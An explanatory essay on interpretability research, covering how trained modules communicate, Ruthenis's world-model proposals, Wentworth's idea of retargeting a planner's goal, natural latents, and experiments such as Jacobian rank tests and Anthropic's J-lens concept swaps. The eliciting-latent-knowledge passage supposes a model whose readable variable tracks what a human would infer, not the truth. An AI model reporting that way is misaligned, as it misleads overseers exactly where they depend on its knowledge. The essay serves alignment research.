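Training adjusts the sender and the receiver together, so their code need not make sense to anyone else. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* gives a hypothetical example of two electronic components in a row, trained together until the pair passes on a 0 as a 0 and a 1 as a 1. Between the components, any voltage below 0.5 or above 4.6 stands for 0, and any voltage from 2.6 to 3.8 stands for 1.

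This code keeps its meaning perfectly, but a researcher who assumed that a higher voltage always means something closer to 1 would misread it. If she raised the voltage from 0.3 to 3 and then to 4.8, the message would change from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so no single threshold separates the two messages.

The essay also offers a guess about which code training will choose. Once the code is fixed, each component can vary internally without regard to the other, so the number of parameter settings compatible with a code is the product of the numbers for each component. In logarithms,

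H(both components | code) = H(first | code) + H(second | code)

where H is the logarithm of the number of settings. The essay expects training to end with a code for which the total is close to its maximum. Suppose one code allows 1,000 settings of the first component and 10 of the second, and another allows 200 of each. The first code has 10,000 combinations and the second 40,000, so the second is more likely, although it is harder on the sender.

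On this view, a regular code has an advantage if a simple rule leaves more parameters free than a long list of exceptions does. A commenter doubted that parameters stay free, because unless the task is very easy for the size of the network, training can use spare capacity to lower the loss a little further, if only by memorising more examples. The commenter suggested looking at which parameters are free on each input separately. For example, the parameters that store the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely on the many inputs that don't require that fact.

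Private codes alone do little to weaken Ruthenis's argument, because his third pile is in a language that nobody knows. He does need the code to be regular. An irregular code would be a bigger problem for him, because if every message had to be decoded separately, studying the channel would save no work over studying features one at a time.

Even a regular code might use concepts that people don't have. A commenter on Ruthenis's post noted that researchers usually look for modules with sparse connections, but a description people can understand has to use human concepts. Some versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis seem to imply that searching for sparse connections and searching for human concepts would lead to the same modules, and the commenter thought making this claim precise would be a good milestone.

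### Formats that depend on context

Ruthenis argues that "expression on person 1" has to mean the same thing in every request, because otherwise the arrangement breaks down. Strictly speaking, the artist only has to know what it means when she receives it. Let m be the message, s the sculpture and c anything else that both parties can observe. A fixed format is a rule

s = g(m)

but the rule

s = g(m, c)

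works just as well for the two of them. They could use one set of words on wet days and another on dry days without any misunderstanding. An outsider who did not know that the weather mattered would find the messages inconsistent.

Each context adds to the work of deciphering. In the example with two people, two contexts would mean learning 30 words instead of 15, which is still little work. With about 167 unrelated sets of words, there would be as many words to learn as sculptures, and the advantage over numbering the sculptures would be gone.

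A defender of Ruthenis could reply that c is part of the message, so the format is fixed. This preserves the definition, but the researcher then has to find every source of the receiver's context. In a transformer, that could be anything earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Switching between codes does require extra machinery in both modules, so training is somewhat less likely to produce it where one code would do. The premise that messages keep their meaning is therefore plausible as a tendency, but it doesn't follow from the modules' cooperation.

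### Edits and their side effects

Changing a network's weights often has unintended effects. Ruthenis expects edits to an interface to be more predictable because an interface exists only for communication between two components. This is reasonable if the interface carries one message at a time, but it may carry several at once. In the three-neuron example from Astral Codex Ten, a message about a cat and a chair also looks like a message about bread.

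Overlap also affects edits. Suppose two messages correspond to directions of length 1 whose cosine similarity is 0.2. Increasing the first message by 5 changes the reading of the second by 5 × 0.2 = 1. Whether this matters depends on how sensitive the receiver is, but with a hundred overlapping messages, an edit is more likely to have a side effect that matters.

An edit can also reach too many receivers or too few. If the planner and the shards read the same channel, a researcher who wants to change only the plan will also change the shards' behaviour. If the planner receives the same fact by several routes, changing one may have no effect, as with the three wires and the majority vote. If the researcher changes only the planner's copy, the planner may treat a bridge as closed while the shards treat it as open. To predict the result of an edit, she needs to know the format, everything that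 reads the channel, and every other route the information can take.

### Finding the channel

The three piles leave out the work of finding the messages. It is clear where a program begins and ends, but an interpretability researcher first has to find a network's modules and work out which activations pass between them. There is no agreed measure of modularity for doing this, and using the camp team's information measure would mean searching an enormous number of partitions. Planners pose a further problem. *Searching for Search* (2022) argues that trying to describe the general class of search algorithms shows that we do not know what "search" is, or which kinds networks are likely to learn.

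Modules also exist at several scales, much as a program has small functions inside larger ones, with an interface at every level. A commenter on Ruthenis's post described studying interfaces as taking a quotient, which means grouping a network's units into submodules and ignoring how each submodule computes its outputs. *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* puts work on clusterability in the same category. Ruthenis's seven channels are all high-level, and the commenter wanted to study lower-level ones too. Those might be easier to find, though each would reveal less.

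Ruthenis calls it highly important to identify modules and understand what modularity is, so his advice to put interfaces first concerns what to decode once researchers can find the modules. He also suggests building the division into the system so that researchers don't have to search for it. An older study trained a world model separately and then trained a much simpler controller on top of it. He thinks doing the same with far more capable systems would be incredibly valuable, though difficult. Researchers would then know where the channel between the two parts was, but they would still have to learn its format.

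He also suggests encouraging parts of a network to share the same internal structure. Shards have no reason to resemble one another inside, so studying each one is like studying another randomly chosen program. If training could give them a common structure, understanding one would help with understanding the rest.

Interfaces might even allow researchers to understand large parts of a very capable system with today's piecemeal methods. Ruthenis would not rely on this, because researchers could not begin until someone had built the system, and by then it would probably be too late.

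### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth had proposed an ambitious use for such a channel a few months before. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he suggests finding an AI system's planner and its internal concept of a suitable goal, then rewriting the planner's input so that the planner pursues that goal. He calls this retargeting the search. The goal might be what the user intends, or corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to accept correction.

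For the proposal to work, some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis has to hold, so that the system has a concept close enough to the chosen goal. The system must also have developed a general-purpose search process, which Wentworth describes in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) as one that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it.

Together these assumptions require a convenient interface. The planner has to take its goal from an identifiable place, in a form that researchers can write. Researchers also have to express the new goal in the system's own concepts, and the goal has to keep its meaning as the system learns more and those concepts change. On Ruthenis's list, the plan is shaped by a summary of many shards' activity, which need not look like one concept. Overwriting that summary would also not affect shards that influence behaviour without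 going through the planner.

Wentworth acknowledges several of these difficulties. He expects that researchers would probably have to compose the goal in the system's internal language instead of finding it ready-made, and that they would have to keep resetting it during training, even while the planner was only partly formed. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He argues that the method would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that the system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers were training it to pursue. The outer alignment problem, choosing a good goal, would remain.

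*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) distinguishes finding where the goal is held from knowing which encoding there corresponds to the goal one wants. A researcher could find the location and still not know what to write to it.

### Why a planner might have a replaceable goal

Wentworth expects the goal to be replaceable mainly because planners break problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A routine that accepts any destination can solve both problems, and he expects training to favour one compact routine over many specialised ones. Ruthenis commented that the world adds pressure towards a general routine, since agents often face situations for which they could not have memorised a response.

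Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, found the argument from subproblems persuasive only for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, and noted that transformers are not recurrent. His objection applies less to a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model then reads its earlier results as input. Vendrov also doubted that training prefers compact solutions. If it did, a model like GPT-3 should be compressible by a factor of 10 to 100, but in his account performance fell sharply after a factor of about 2. Lucius Bushnaq replied that a solution with half of its directions free would already occupy a very broad basin.

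The goal input is also harder to edit when the planner breaks problems into smaller ones, because the same input holds the final destination at one moment and an intermediate one at the next. If a researcher fixed it permanently at Portland, the planner would look for a route to Portland even when it needed one to Sacramento. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes changing only the "outermost call", which sets the overall problem. The researcher therefore has to distinguish final goals from temporary ones, even though both may have the same format.

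### Skills that serve only one goal

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems we care about would work by retargetable search. He also argued that changing the goal might not be enough, because a planner can't consider every possible plan and the result depends heavily on which ones it generates. If it generates a million plans for winning a game and then chooses among them by a new standard, there may be no good plan to choose.

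Shah gave the example of A\*, a standard algorithm for finding paths, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. Changing the goal would require changing the estimate, and a powerful system's estimates might be very specific to its old goal. Wentworth replied that a system can generate such estimates by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance. The same formula gives a distance of 5 units from (0, 0) to a goal at (3, 4) and 10 units to a goal at (6, 8).

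The formula carries over because both goals are places in the same maze. Another commenter raised a harder case, the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with very specialised ways of judging whether a position will lead to a win. The commenter imagined asking it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. That goal is trivial, since a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, but finishing with as many pawns as possible would make the same point. Stockfish's search could work with the new goal, but its tables of endgame positions would be useless until someone recomputed them.

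The two sides are largely describing different systems. Shah agreed that a planner could plausibly call a general search routine repeatedly, and that his worry about A\* does not clearly apply to such a planner, but he still expected search to play a minor part in systems tuned closely to their training. They differed in the same way about people. Wentworth thought that someone with enough access to an adult's brain could retarget that person's search, and Shah disagreed. Wentworth conceded that people mostly act on stored solutions and seldom use general search, so the retargeted person would be quite unlike a normal human.

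If most of a system's capability comes from specialised skills, retargeting it will leave it less capable than a system trained for the new goal from the start. The commenter who raised Stockfish thought that even moderate competition would make this a serious handicap. Another replied that researchers with such good tools could probably retarget all the systems that mattered, which might then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. A further suggestion was to leave the planner alone and use knowledge of its goal to guide a new round of training. This requires an interface that researchers can read, even if they cannot safely rewrite it.

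In *The Plan* (2025), retargeting was still the last step of Wentworth's programme, to follow enough progress on agency and abstraction to make interpretability reliable. The idea also prompted a small experiment that year. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a search for goals inside a small reinforcement learning agent, which had learned by trial and error in a simple open-ended environment. According to *Searching for Goals*, an account of the same study, the agent had goal-dependent reflexes that the researcher could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning towards a goal to retarget.

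## The claim that a world model forms a separate, uniform module

Ruthenis had the highest hopes for channels that involve the world model. Within weeks of his post on interfaces, he published a follow-up, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*. He asks readers to imagine researchers who can read and edit everything an advanced AI system knows, but cannot see its plans, goals or habits. He argues that this would be enough to align the system, and that it is easier than any other goal that would be enough. His case depends on four claims:

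- The system keeps its knowledge of the world in one part, separate from its goals and heuristics.
- The entries in that part share a format.
- The entries match concepts that people have or could learn.
- Reading and editing the entries is enough for alignment.

Any of these could be true without the others. A system could store all its knowledge in one place using concepts unfamiliar to humans, or it could use familiar concepts but store them in many different places.

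### One store of knowledge

Ruthenis uses Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem to show that a capable system needs a world model at all. Suppose a system learns from data but can keep only a summary of it. To choose the best actions later, it has to keep everything in the data that affects which action is best. A system that learns to drive can forget about planes in the sky, but it has to know about heavy clouds, because rain affects visibility and handling.

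The theorem does not imply that the system keeps this information in one place. Ruthenis supports that further claim with the example of an AI system that plays chess and argues with people. If the two activities never mix, it can have a separate model for each. But if its opponent talks to it during the game, a heated argument may lead to bad moves, and a lost game may affect the argument. The system then has to use what it learns in one activity when doing the other. A planner also cannot predict which facts a plan will require, so it needs access to all of them.

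He expects goals and heuristics to stay outside this store because heuristics can be simpler if they draw on shared concepts. "If you see bright light, close your eyes" is a simple rule. An equally simple rule can produce complicated behaviour if its trigger is an abstract concept already in the world model. A system can also learn about the world by predicting its own inputs, whatever its goals are.

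These arguments show that any fact may have to reach any decision, but many small, well-connected stores could also achieve this. The need for universal access even counts against modularity in the sense of limited exchange, since the more freely the planner and the heuristics use the world model, the more information crosses its boundary. Ruthenis also cites Stanislas Dehaene's model of consciousness, in which the brain pools information when we are conscious. But in Dehaene's account the information stays in separate compartments the rest of the time, which suggests several stores whose contents are temporarily brought together.

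Ruthenis himself places some knowledge outside the store. People who imagine walking through a dark forest may feel afraid and expect a predator, and he thinks heuristics produce both reactions. A researcher who read only a system's stored concepts could miss that the system expects danger.

Ruthenis also admits that language models did not seem to pool their knowledge. ROME, a 2022 method for editing single facts, could make a model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. But when the conversation was about Rome, the model did not mention the tower. Editing a fact about cheese likewise did not change what the model wrote about particular cheeses. Ruthenis suggests that the unified store may exist but nobody has found it, that it may appear only in more capable systems, or that nothing pushes networks to develop one. He is fairly sure the truth is a mixture of the first two. Those two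 explanations would fit almost any negative result in a current network, which makes the claim hard to test.

### One format for every entry

The same need for access leads Ruthenis to expect the world model to encode concepts in a consistent and stable format, so that the planner and the heuristics can keep finding them as the system learns. An advanced system would also have to edit its world model while running, so Ruthenis expects it to have functions for adding a concept, merging two, or fetching everything connected to one. Each function can work on every entry only if the entries share some structure. Researchers who had learned that structure could then read the whole world model.

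The argument is strongest for the planner, which may need any concept. A heuristic needs only the few concepts that trigger it, so it could work even if each were encoded differently.

Ruthenis also divides the world model into a repository of concepts and a simulation engine that runs imagined scenarios. Most of his arguments apply only to the repository. The simulations would draw on heuristics, which could change the imagined scene in ways that are hard to follow. They would also draw on sensory information that may have a different format.

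This matters because much of a system's knowledge may not be stored in the repository. Ruthenis calls world models lazy, in the programmer's sense that they work out details only on demand. Most people have no stored picture of a triangular lightbulb but can imagine one. Similarly, a researcher might find an AI system's concepts of a market and a drought without finding its prediction of how a drought would affect the market. To learn that, she would have to run the simulation engine or wait for the system to run it.

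### Why the concepts might match ours

Ruthenis relies here on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the best summaries depend mainly on the world and not on the mind that makes them, so different minds should converge on the same ones. In the standard example, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes trying to predict the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a long time, from starting conditions known only to finite precision. Collisions magnify the small errors until the original measurements are useless. *The Plan − 2025 Update* explains that chaos quickly wipes out all information about the gas except its energy, number of particles and volume. Anyone who wants to predict the gas much later should therefore keep track of these three quantities, whatever their goals. Wentworth's technical work on the hypothesis nevertheless did not persuade Soares.

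A smaller example shows what makes a summary natural. Suppose a room is either hot or cold, with equal probability. It has nine temperature sensors on the left and nine on the right, and each is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others. A hot reading from one sensor on the left raises the chance of a hot reading from one on the right from 50% to 82%. But if we already know that the room is hot, the chance is 90% whatever the left sensor reads. If T is the state of the room and L and R are the readings on each side, then

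P(L, R | T) = P(L | T) × P(R | T)

In other words, T screens off the two sides from each other. It contains everything that either side can tell us about the other.

We can also work out T from either side alone, because a majority vote of nine sensors is wrong less than one time in a thousand. A natural latent is a summary that meets both conditions: the parts are independent of each other given the summary, and we can recover the summary from any one part.

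The conditions rule out summaries that contain too much or too little. A full list of the left-hand readings screens off the two sides from each other, but nobody could recover that list from the right-hand sensors. An empty summary is easy to recover from either side but does not screen off the sides from each other.

### What the natural-latents theorems guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain them with different hidden variables. They show that the natural-latent conditions guarantee that one agent's variables are a function of the other's, which makes translation possible.

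The main idea has a short proof when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's variable A can be recovered from either side of the room, so that A = f(L) = g(R), and Bob's variable B screens off L from R. Once B is fixed, f(L) and g(R) are independent. They are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. Fixing B therefore fixes A, so A is a function of B. For example, if A is whether the room is hot and B is the exact heater setting, each setting must determine whether the room is hot. B may not be a function of A, because knowing that the room is hot need not reveal the exact setting. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

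Wentworth and Lorell's theorems also still apply when their conditions hold with small errors, which matters in the sensor example because one side occasionally gives the wrong answer.

The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is more of a problem for interpretability. Researchers most want to understand an AI system where it predicts better than they do, and the theorem does not directly apply in those cases. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. It does not provide a way to find the variable among a network's activations, or establish whether the network stores it in one place.

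The result also depends on how we divide the world into parts. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, a later post by Ruthenis, points out that "dog" is not a natural latent over a dog's atoms, because we cannot tell from one atom what animal it came from. We can tell from a skull, a strand of DNA or a bark, but only if we already know that we are dealing with an ordinary animal, since a dog's head could also belong to a statue.

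Even natural concepts can divide the world in incompatible ways. One can sort people by nationality, profession or political movement, and no set of summaries by nationality will yield the concept of a mathematician. Ruthenis does not see this as a problem, since all these concepts reflect real patterns. A commenter on the 2023 post did, because a system might, depending on its training, have several rough versions of a human concept and leave out other ways of dividing the world. Another commenter was very optimistic about finding chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding human values. That pessimism is awkward for Ruthenis because most of his routes to alignment need abstract concepts.

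### Why reading the world model might be enough

People care about things like their friends' happiness, but developers can train a system only on what they can measure. Ruthenis calls this the pointers problem and thinks a readable world model would solve it, because developers could define a goal using the system's own concept of happiness instead of a measurement like the number of smiles a camera records.

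He suggests that developers could fine-tune the system towards such a goal, or retarget the system's search to it, as Wentworth proposed. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-making part on it, which would avoid any bad goals the old system had learned. With a better theory of agency, they might write the planner by hand.

The goal might be human values or corrigibility, if the world model contains either concept. If not, Ruthenis suggests telling the system to do what its instructions mean. Researchers who can translate between the system's concepts and their own presumably know what makes a translation correct, so they could require the system to translate their instructions correctly. If neither approach works, they could study the extracted world model for knowledge that might help them solve the rest of the problem.

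All of this requires researchers to know when they have found the right concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner feeds to a human. Neither the AI system nor the human observes the actual shapes of nearby objects, but the AI system may guess them much better than the human can. Since developers don't observe the shapes either, they cannot make the training objective depend directly on the shapes.

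Reading the drone's world model may not get around this, because the model could contain one variable for an object's actual shape and another for the shape a person would infer from the feeds. The two agree whenever the person is right, so tests on easy cases cannot distinguish them. They differ only where people make mistakes, which is also where people need the AI system's knowledge. Being able to read both variables does not show which is which, though a theory of how world models represent such things might help.

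### A planner may need very little of the world

The Gooder Regulator theorem says that a system needs to keep whatever affects its decisions, which may be much less than we would normally call a model of the world. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made a related point about planning in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A planner can score an action a in a state s as

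r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, v(s′) is an estimate of how good that state is, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and functions v if this calculation, averaged over the actions each policy would take, gives the same results in both models. A planner that needs only those results can use either model.

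Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a river and cares only about its average delivery time. It can use a bridge or take a detour, in any of three worlds:

| World | Minutes by bridge | Minutes by detour | What the model stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood slows traffic | 30 | 20 | 30, 20 |
| A parade slows traffic | 30 | 20 | 30, 20 |
| A drawbridge sticks half the time | 10 or 50, equally likely | 20 | 30, 20 |

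The robot should take the detour in all three worlds, and it needs only two numbers to make that choice. A researcher who could read this model perfectly still could not learn from it whether there was a flood or that the drawbridge was unpredictable. The model might be separate and have a consistent format, but it would not contain the concepts she was looking for. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learned a similar kind of model, which did not have to reconstruct what the program observed.

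The three worlds stop being equivalent when the robot has more goals. If it has to deliver within 15 minutes, taking the bridge works half the time in the drawbridge world and never in the others. If it has to keep its cargo dry, it needs to know about the flood. Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one considers more policies and functions, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. Value equivalence is therefore a strong objection to expecting a rich world model in a narrow system, but a weaker one for a system with many goals.

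### A world model that can be recovered from behaviour

Richens, Everitt and Abel reached a result more favourable to Ruthenis in *General agents need world models* (2025). They prove that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or pursues more complex goals. They also show how to extract the model from the agent's policy, using only its choices.

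Bets on a slot machine illustrate how an agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose the machine pays out with probability p, which the agent knows well but we don't. For every r from 0 to 99, we ask the agent to bet on either "at most r wins" or "more than r wins" in 100 plays. If it bets on "more than r" up to r = 29 and on "at most r" from r = 30, then p must be between 0.29 and 0.31. From a bet on a single play, we would learn only whether the agent thought p was above or below one half.

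This doesn't show how the agent stores what it knows. One agent might store the number 0.3 and calculate each bet from it. Another might have a table of 100 memorised answers. Both make the same choices, so we would recover the same model from both. But the second agent doesn't store 0.3 anywhere, so we would have to change 30 answers to make it act as if p were 0.6. In the first agent, we could change one number.

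The theorem of Richens and colleagues therefore supports the claim that general agents know a lot about their environment, but not that they keep this knowledge in a separate module. Efficiency gives some reason to expect more than a table of memorised answers, because the number of answers grows quickly with the number of goals, whereas one stored probability can be used for all of them. This is a reason for different decisions to share stored facts, but it does not show that the facts are stored together or in the same format.

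### Building a world model instead of finding one

In September 2025, Ruthenis published five posts on a new plan. He now wants a process that takes in data and produces a world model that people can read, written in something like Python, rather than looking for the world model inside a trained network. In *Research Agenda*, the first post, he says that networks may well contain neat structures, but we do not have the "key" for deciphering them.

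He also stopped trying to align a general AI system directly, because he thought there was too little time to do the remaining research. In particular, he wanted to avoid the problem of how a system's values might change as it reflects on them. Using the world model for its knowledge, which had been the last resort in 2023, became the plan in 2025. The model would provide knowledge such as how to enhance human intelligence, interpret neural networks or even solve alignment.

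Ruthenis kept the natural abstraction hypothesis and the idea of a well-organised world model with no agent attached. He would now build in the separation and the format instead of relying on training to produce them.

The method compresses a large set of data into its shortest description, which should include each repeated pattern only once. A description of a toy shop might give the features common to all toys once, then those common to all toy cars, and then only the details of each car. The description could use a new notation that is better than Python, but that notation would have to be defined in Python, and the definition would count towards the total length. Defining it as a neural network would take a lot of space, because every parameter would have to be listed. Ruthenis therefore expects the shortest definition to consist of small steps that people can follow.

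A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* questioned whether the shortest description would contain such high-level patterns. If the laws of physics are simple, the commenter argued, those laws and the initial state of the universe already determine everything that follows, so adding dogs and markets would only lengthen the description. Ruthenis conceded the point, but then suggested that predicting further into the future requires ever more digits of the initial state, and that describing later structures might be a shorter way to specify those digits. He called this reasoning "pretty raw".

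Another commenter thought that a good world model needs an agent to decide what to learn. One could discover endless facts about wrinkled shirts, for example, and only someone with goals has a reason to study one thing instead of another. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the training data and combine the concepts themselves. That might work for a world model that researchers build, but a trained agent's goals would influence what it learned, so its world model would reflect those goals even if the agent stored the goals elsewhere.

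A third objection was that powerful predictors have to be complex, as Shane Legg proved in 2006. Ruthenis answered that complex things can still be easy to navigate, just as anyone can look up a Wikipedia article without holding the whole site in their head.

Much of the method does not exist yet. Ruthenis considered the theory of extracting shared information well developed, but had not formalised how to recognise a familiar object in a new form, and had barely begun to work out how to sort raw data into suitable examples. The algorithm in his first detailed post also examines every subset of the variables, and a hundred variables have more than 10³⁰ subsets. He has since estimated a 50% chance of having the necessary theory by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. He thinks that even with that theory, making the algorithm fast enough to run could require an insight as big as deep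 learning, and that this might doom the project.

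## Detecting an interface inside a trained network

Ruthenis decided to build a readable world model because he saw no key to the structures inside trained networks. Other researchers have kept looking for one. Four findings together would be good evidence that they had found an interface:

- The channel is narrow, so it carries much less than the parts on either side of it represent.
- A message means the same thing on different inputs.
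- Several parts of the network read the channel or write to it.
- Replacing one message with another changes the network's behaviour in the way their meanings predict.

An interface does not strictly need several readers, since two modules can share a private channel. But if a message has only one reader, it is hard to separate what the message means from how that reader happens to respond. If parts with different jobs all respond as though a message stood for France, the meaning probably belongs to the message. Replacing the message tests whether the network uses it. This matters because a researcher may be able to work out a country from activations that nothing later in the network depends on.

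### Looking for a narrow point

Suppose a network turns ten inputs into ten outputs, but everything has to pass through two numbers in the middle. Let A be the table of how the two middle numbers respond to small changes in the inputs, and B the table of how the outputs respond to the middle numbers. The Jacobian, which describes how each output responds to each input, is then

J = BA

The rank of J cannot be higher than 2, so a researcher can detect the narrow point without knowing where it is by computing J and counting the singular values clearly above zero.

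The SERI MATS researchers who compared texts in OPT also tried this on the 125-million-parameter model, whose residual stream has 768 numbers per token. They tested the first attention block and the first dense (feed-forward) layer separately. With two tokens, the input had 1,536 numbers and the dense layer had about 1,240 nonzero singular values. With 34 tokens, the input had 26,112 numbers and the dense layer had about 9,200 nonzero singular values. The attention block showed no clear limit in either case.

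The dense layer's limited rank may come from having few active neurons rather than from an interface. The layer processes each token separately, so its rank is the sum of the ranks for the individual tokens. The average per token is 620 for the short input and 270 for the long one. OPT's neurons output zero when their total input is negative, and small changes to that input leave the output at zero. The rank for a token therefore cannot exceed the number of active neurons. The next token may activate a different set of neurons, in which case there is no fixed channel to decode.

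Residual connections make the test much less useful for a whole model. If a layer adds g(x) to its input x, its Jacobian is I + G, where G is the Jacobian of g. Even if g passes everything through a single number, so that G has rank 1, I + G has rank at least 767 for one token. The researchers left out the residual connections to avoid this, but they could then test only individual blocks, not the channels between distant layers, which run through those connections.

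Longer inputs are also a problem because the Jacobian has (768n)² entries for n tokens. The calculation took about five seconds for two tokens and twenty minutes for 34. For 768 tokens, the Jacobian would have about 350 billion entries and take up 1.4 terabytes. Short inputs can't replace long ones, because a channel that can carry 5,000 numbers does not restrict a two-token input, which has only 1,536.

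### Channels between attention heads

The residual stream is a wide channel that all the layers share, but two components can use a few of its directions as a narrow channel between them. The earlier component writes a signal along those directions, the later one reads it, and the layers in between leave the signal mostly unchanged.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, report that the language models they studied write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, each spanned by only a few independent directions, and that later layers read them. To find these subspaces, they used singular value decomposition to split each attention head's weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another.

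Splitting the tables helps because comparing whole heads can hide a narrow channel. For example, one head might write along 64 perpendicular directions in a 768-dimensional stream, and a later head might read along 64. If the directions are random, the squared cosine similarities of all 4,096 write-read pairs add up to about 5.3, and one perfectly matched pair raises the total only to about 6.2. That pair is easy to spot when the pairs are compared individually, because it scores 1 while a typical unrelated pair scores about 1/768.

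With this method, Merullo and colleagues used only the heads' weights to predict interactions that earlier researchers had described between heads in different layers. The weights are the same for every input, so the route is too. Matching weights do not show how much a model uses the route, but the models' mistakes suggest that the route's narrowness matters. Merullo and colleagues found that a model has trouble copying the right item from its context when many items crowd the limited space. If items occupied evenly spaced directions in a plane, for example, neighbours would be 90 degrees apart with four items but only 18 degrees apart with twenty, giving them a cosine similarity of 0.95.

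### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether two networks use similar formats. A researcher takes the front of network A and the back of network B, freezes the weights of both, and joins them with a simple map such as

h_B = M h_A + c

where h_A and h_B are activations at the join. She trains only M and c. If the combined network performs almost as well as B, the front of A provides what the back of B needs, in a form that a simple map can translate.

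Suppose A has one neuron for temperature t and another for humidity u, while B expects t + u and t − u. A linear map can translate A's format into B's perfectly, but it cannot translate the voltage code described earlier, in which 0.3 and 4.8 volts both stand for 0 and 3 volts stands for 1, because a straight line cannot rise from 0 to 1 and then fall back to 0. A failed stitch may therefore mean that A uses a more complicated format rather than that it lacks the information.

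Success suggests that a format is more than an accident of one training run. It does not show that the channel is narrow or that it lies between modules, since a researcher can cut a network anywhere. It also does not show that the messages mean the same thing in both networks. If network A recognises ships by the blue water around them and network B recognises them by their hulls, training can produce a map that turns "blue" into "hull". The combined network will do well on ordinary photographs but fail on a ship in dry dock. The bridges that Gao and colleagues trained between sparse and dense transformers could have the same problem.

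Researchers can also connect a network's middle layer directly to its final step, which turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token. They call this shortcut a lens. The logit lens uses no map, so it relies on the format staying the same from layer to layer. The tuned lens uses a map trained to predict the network's final output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens predicted the output best at every depth but often skipped the intermediate steps. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant c, which is the same for every input, so a trained map can improve predictions without translating anything.

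### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, calculated their map from derivatives instead of training it. For each layer ℓ, they took

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. They averaged over tokens and over a thousand samples of text. Combining J_ℓ with the network's final step gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary, called its J-lens vector. On average, increasing the activation along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider", either immediately or later.

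The OPT study computed a Jacobian for one input at a time. Averaging over many inputs removes effects specific to one context, which makes the result a better candidate for a message with a fixed meaning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

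There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, and together they may span all of it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. If the stream had two dimensions and each sum used only one vector, the J-space would be a set of rays from the origin, not the whole plane.

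The J-space carried recognisable content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. In these layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The number of separate ideas was smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were detectable at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 words on the list were detectable after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Many active vectors can therefore represent a single idea, such as "animals".

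The J-space carries only a few messages at once, but in the middle layers the J-lens vectors spread over most of the dimensions of the residual stream. A search for a low-rank Jacobian would therefore not find this channel. The channel is also not a bottleneck, because information can take other routes through the rest of the residual stream.

### Replacing one concept with another

To replace "spider" with "ant", Gurnee and colleagues write an activation as

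h = a·v_spider + b·v_ant + the rest

and swap the numbers a and b. If a is 6 and b is 1, the new activation has 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant", while the rest stays the same. In the example about the animal that spins webs, this changed the answer from 8 to 6.

The experiment used 50 factual questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, and replaced the concept in that step with a random one from the same category. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work merely because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

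The researchers also tested whether other activations could serve the same function. They found directions for concepts without using the lens, then divided each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The experiment used two tasks. In one, the model named an item, such as a sport, that it had chosen from a category. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step.

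| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step question: new answer is the top output |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

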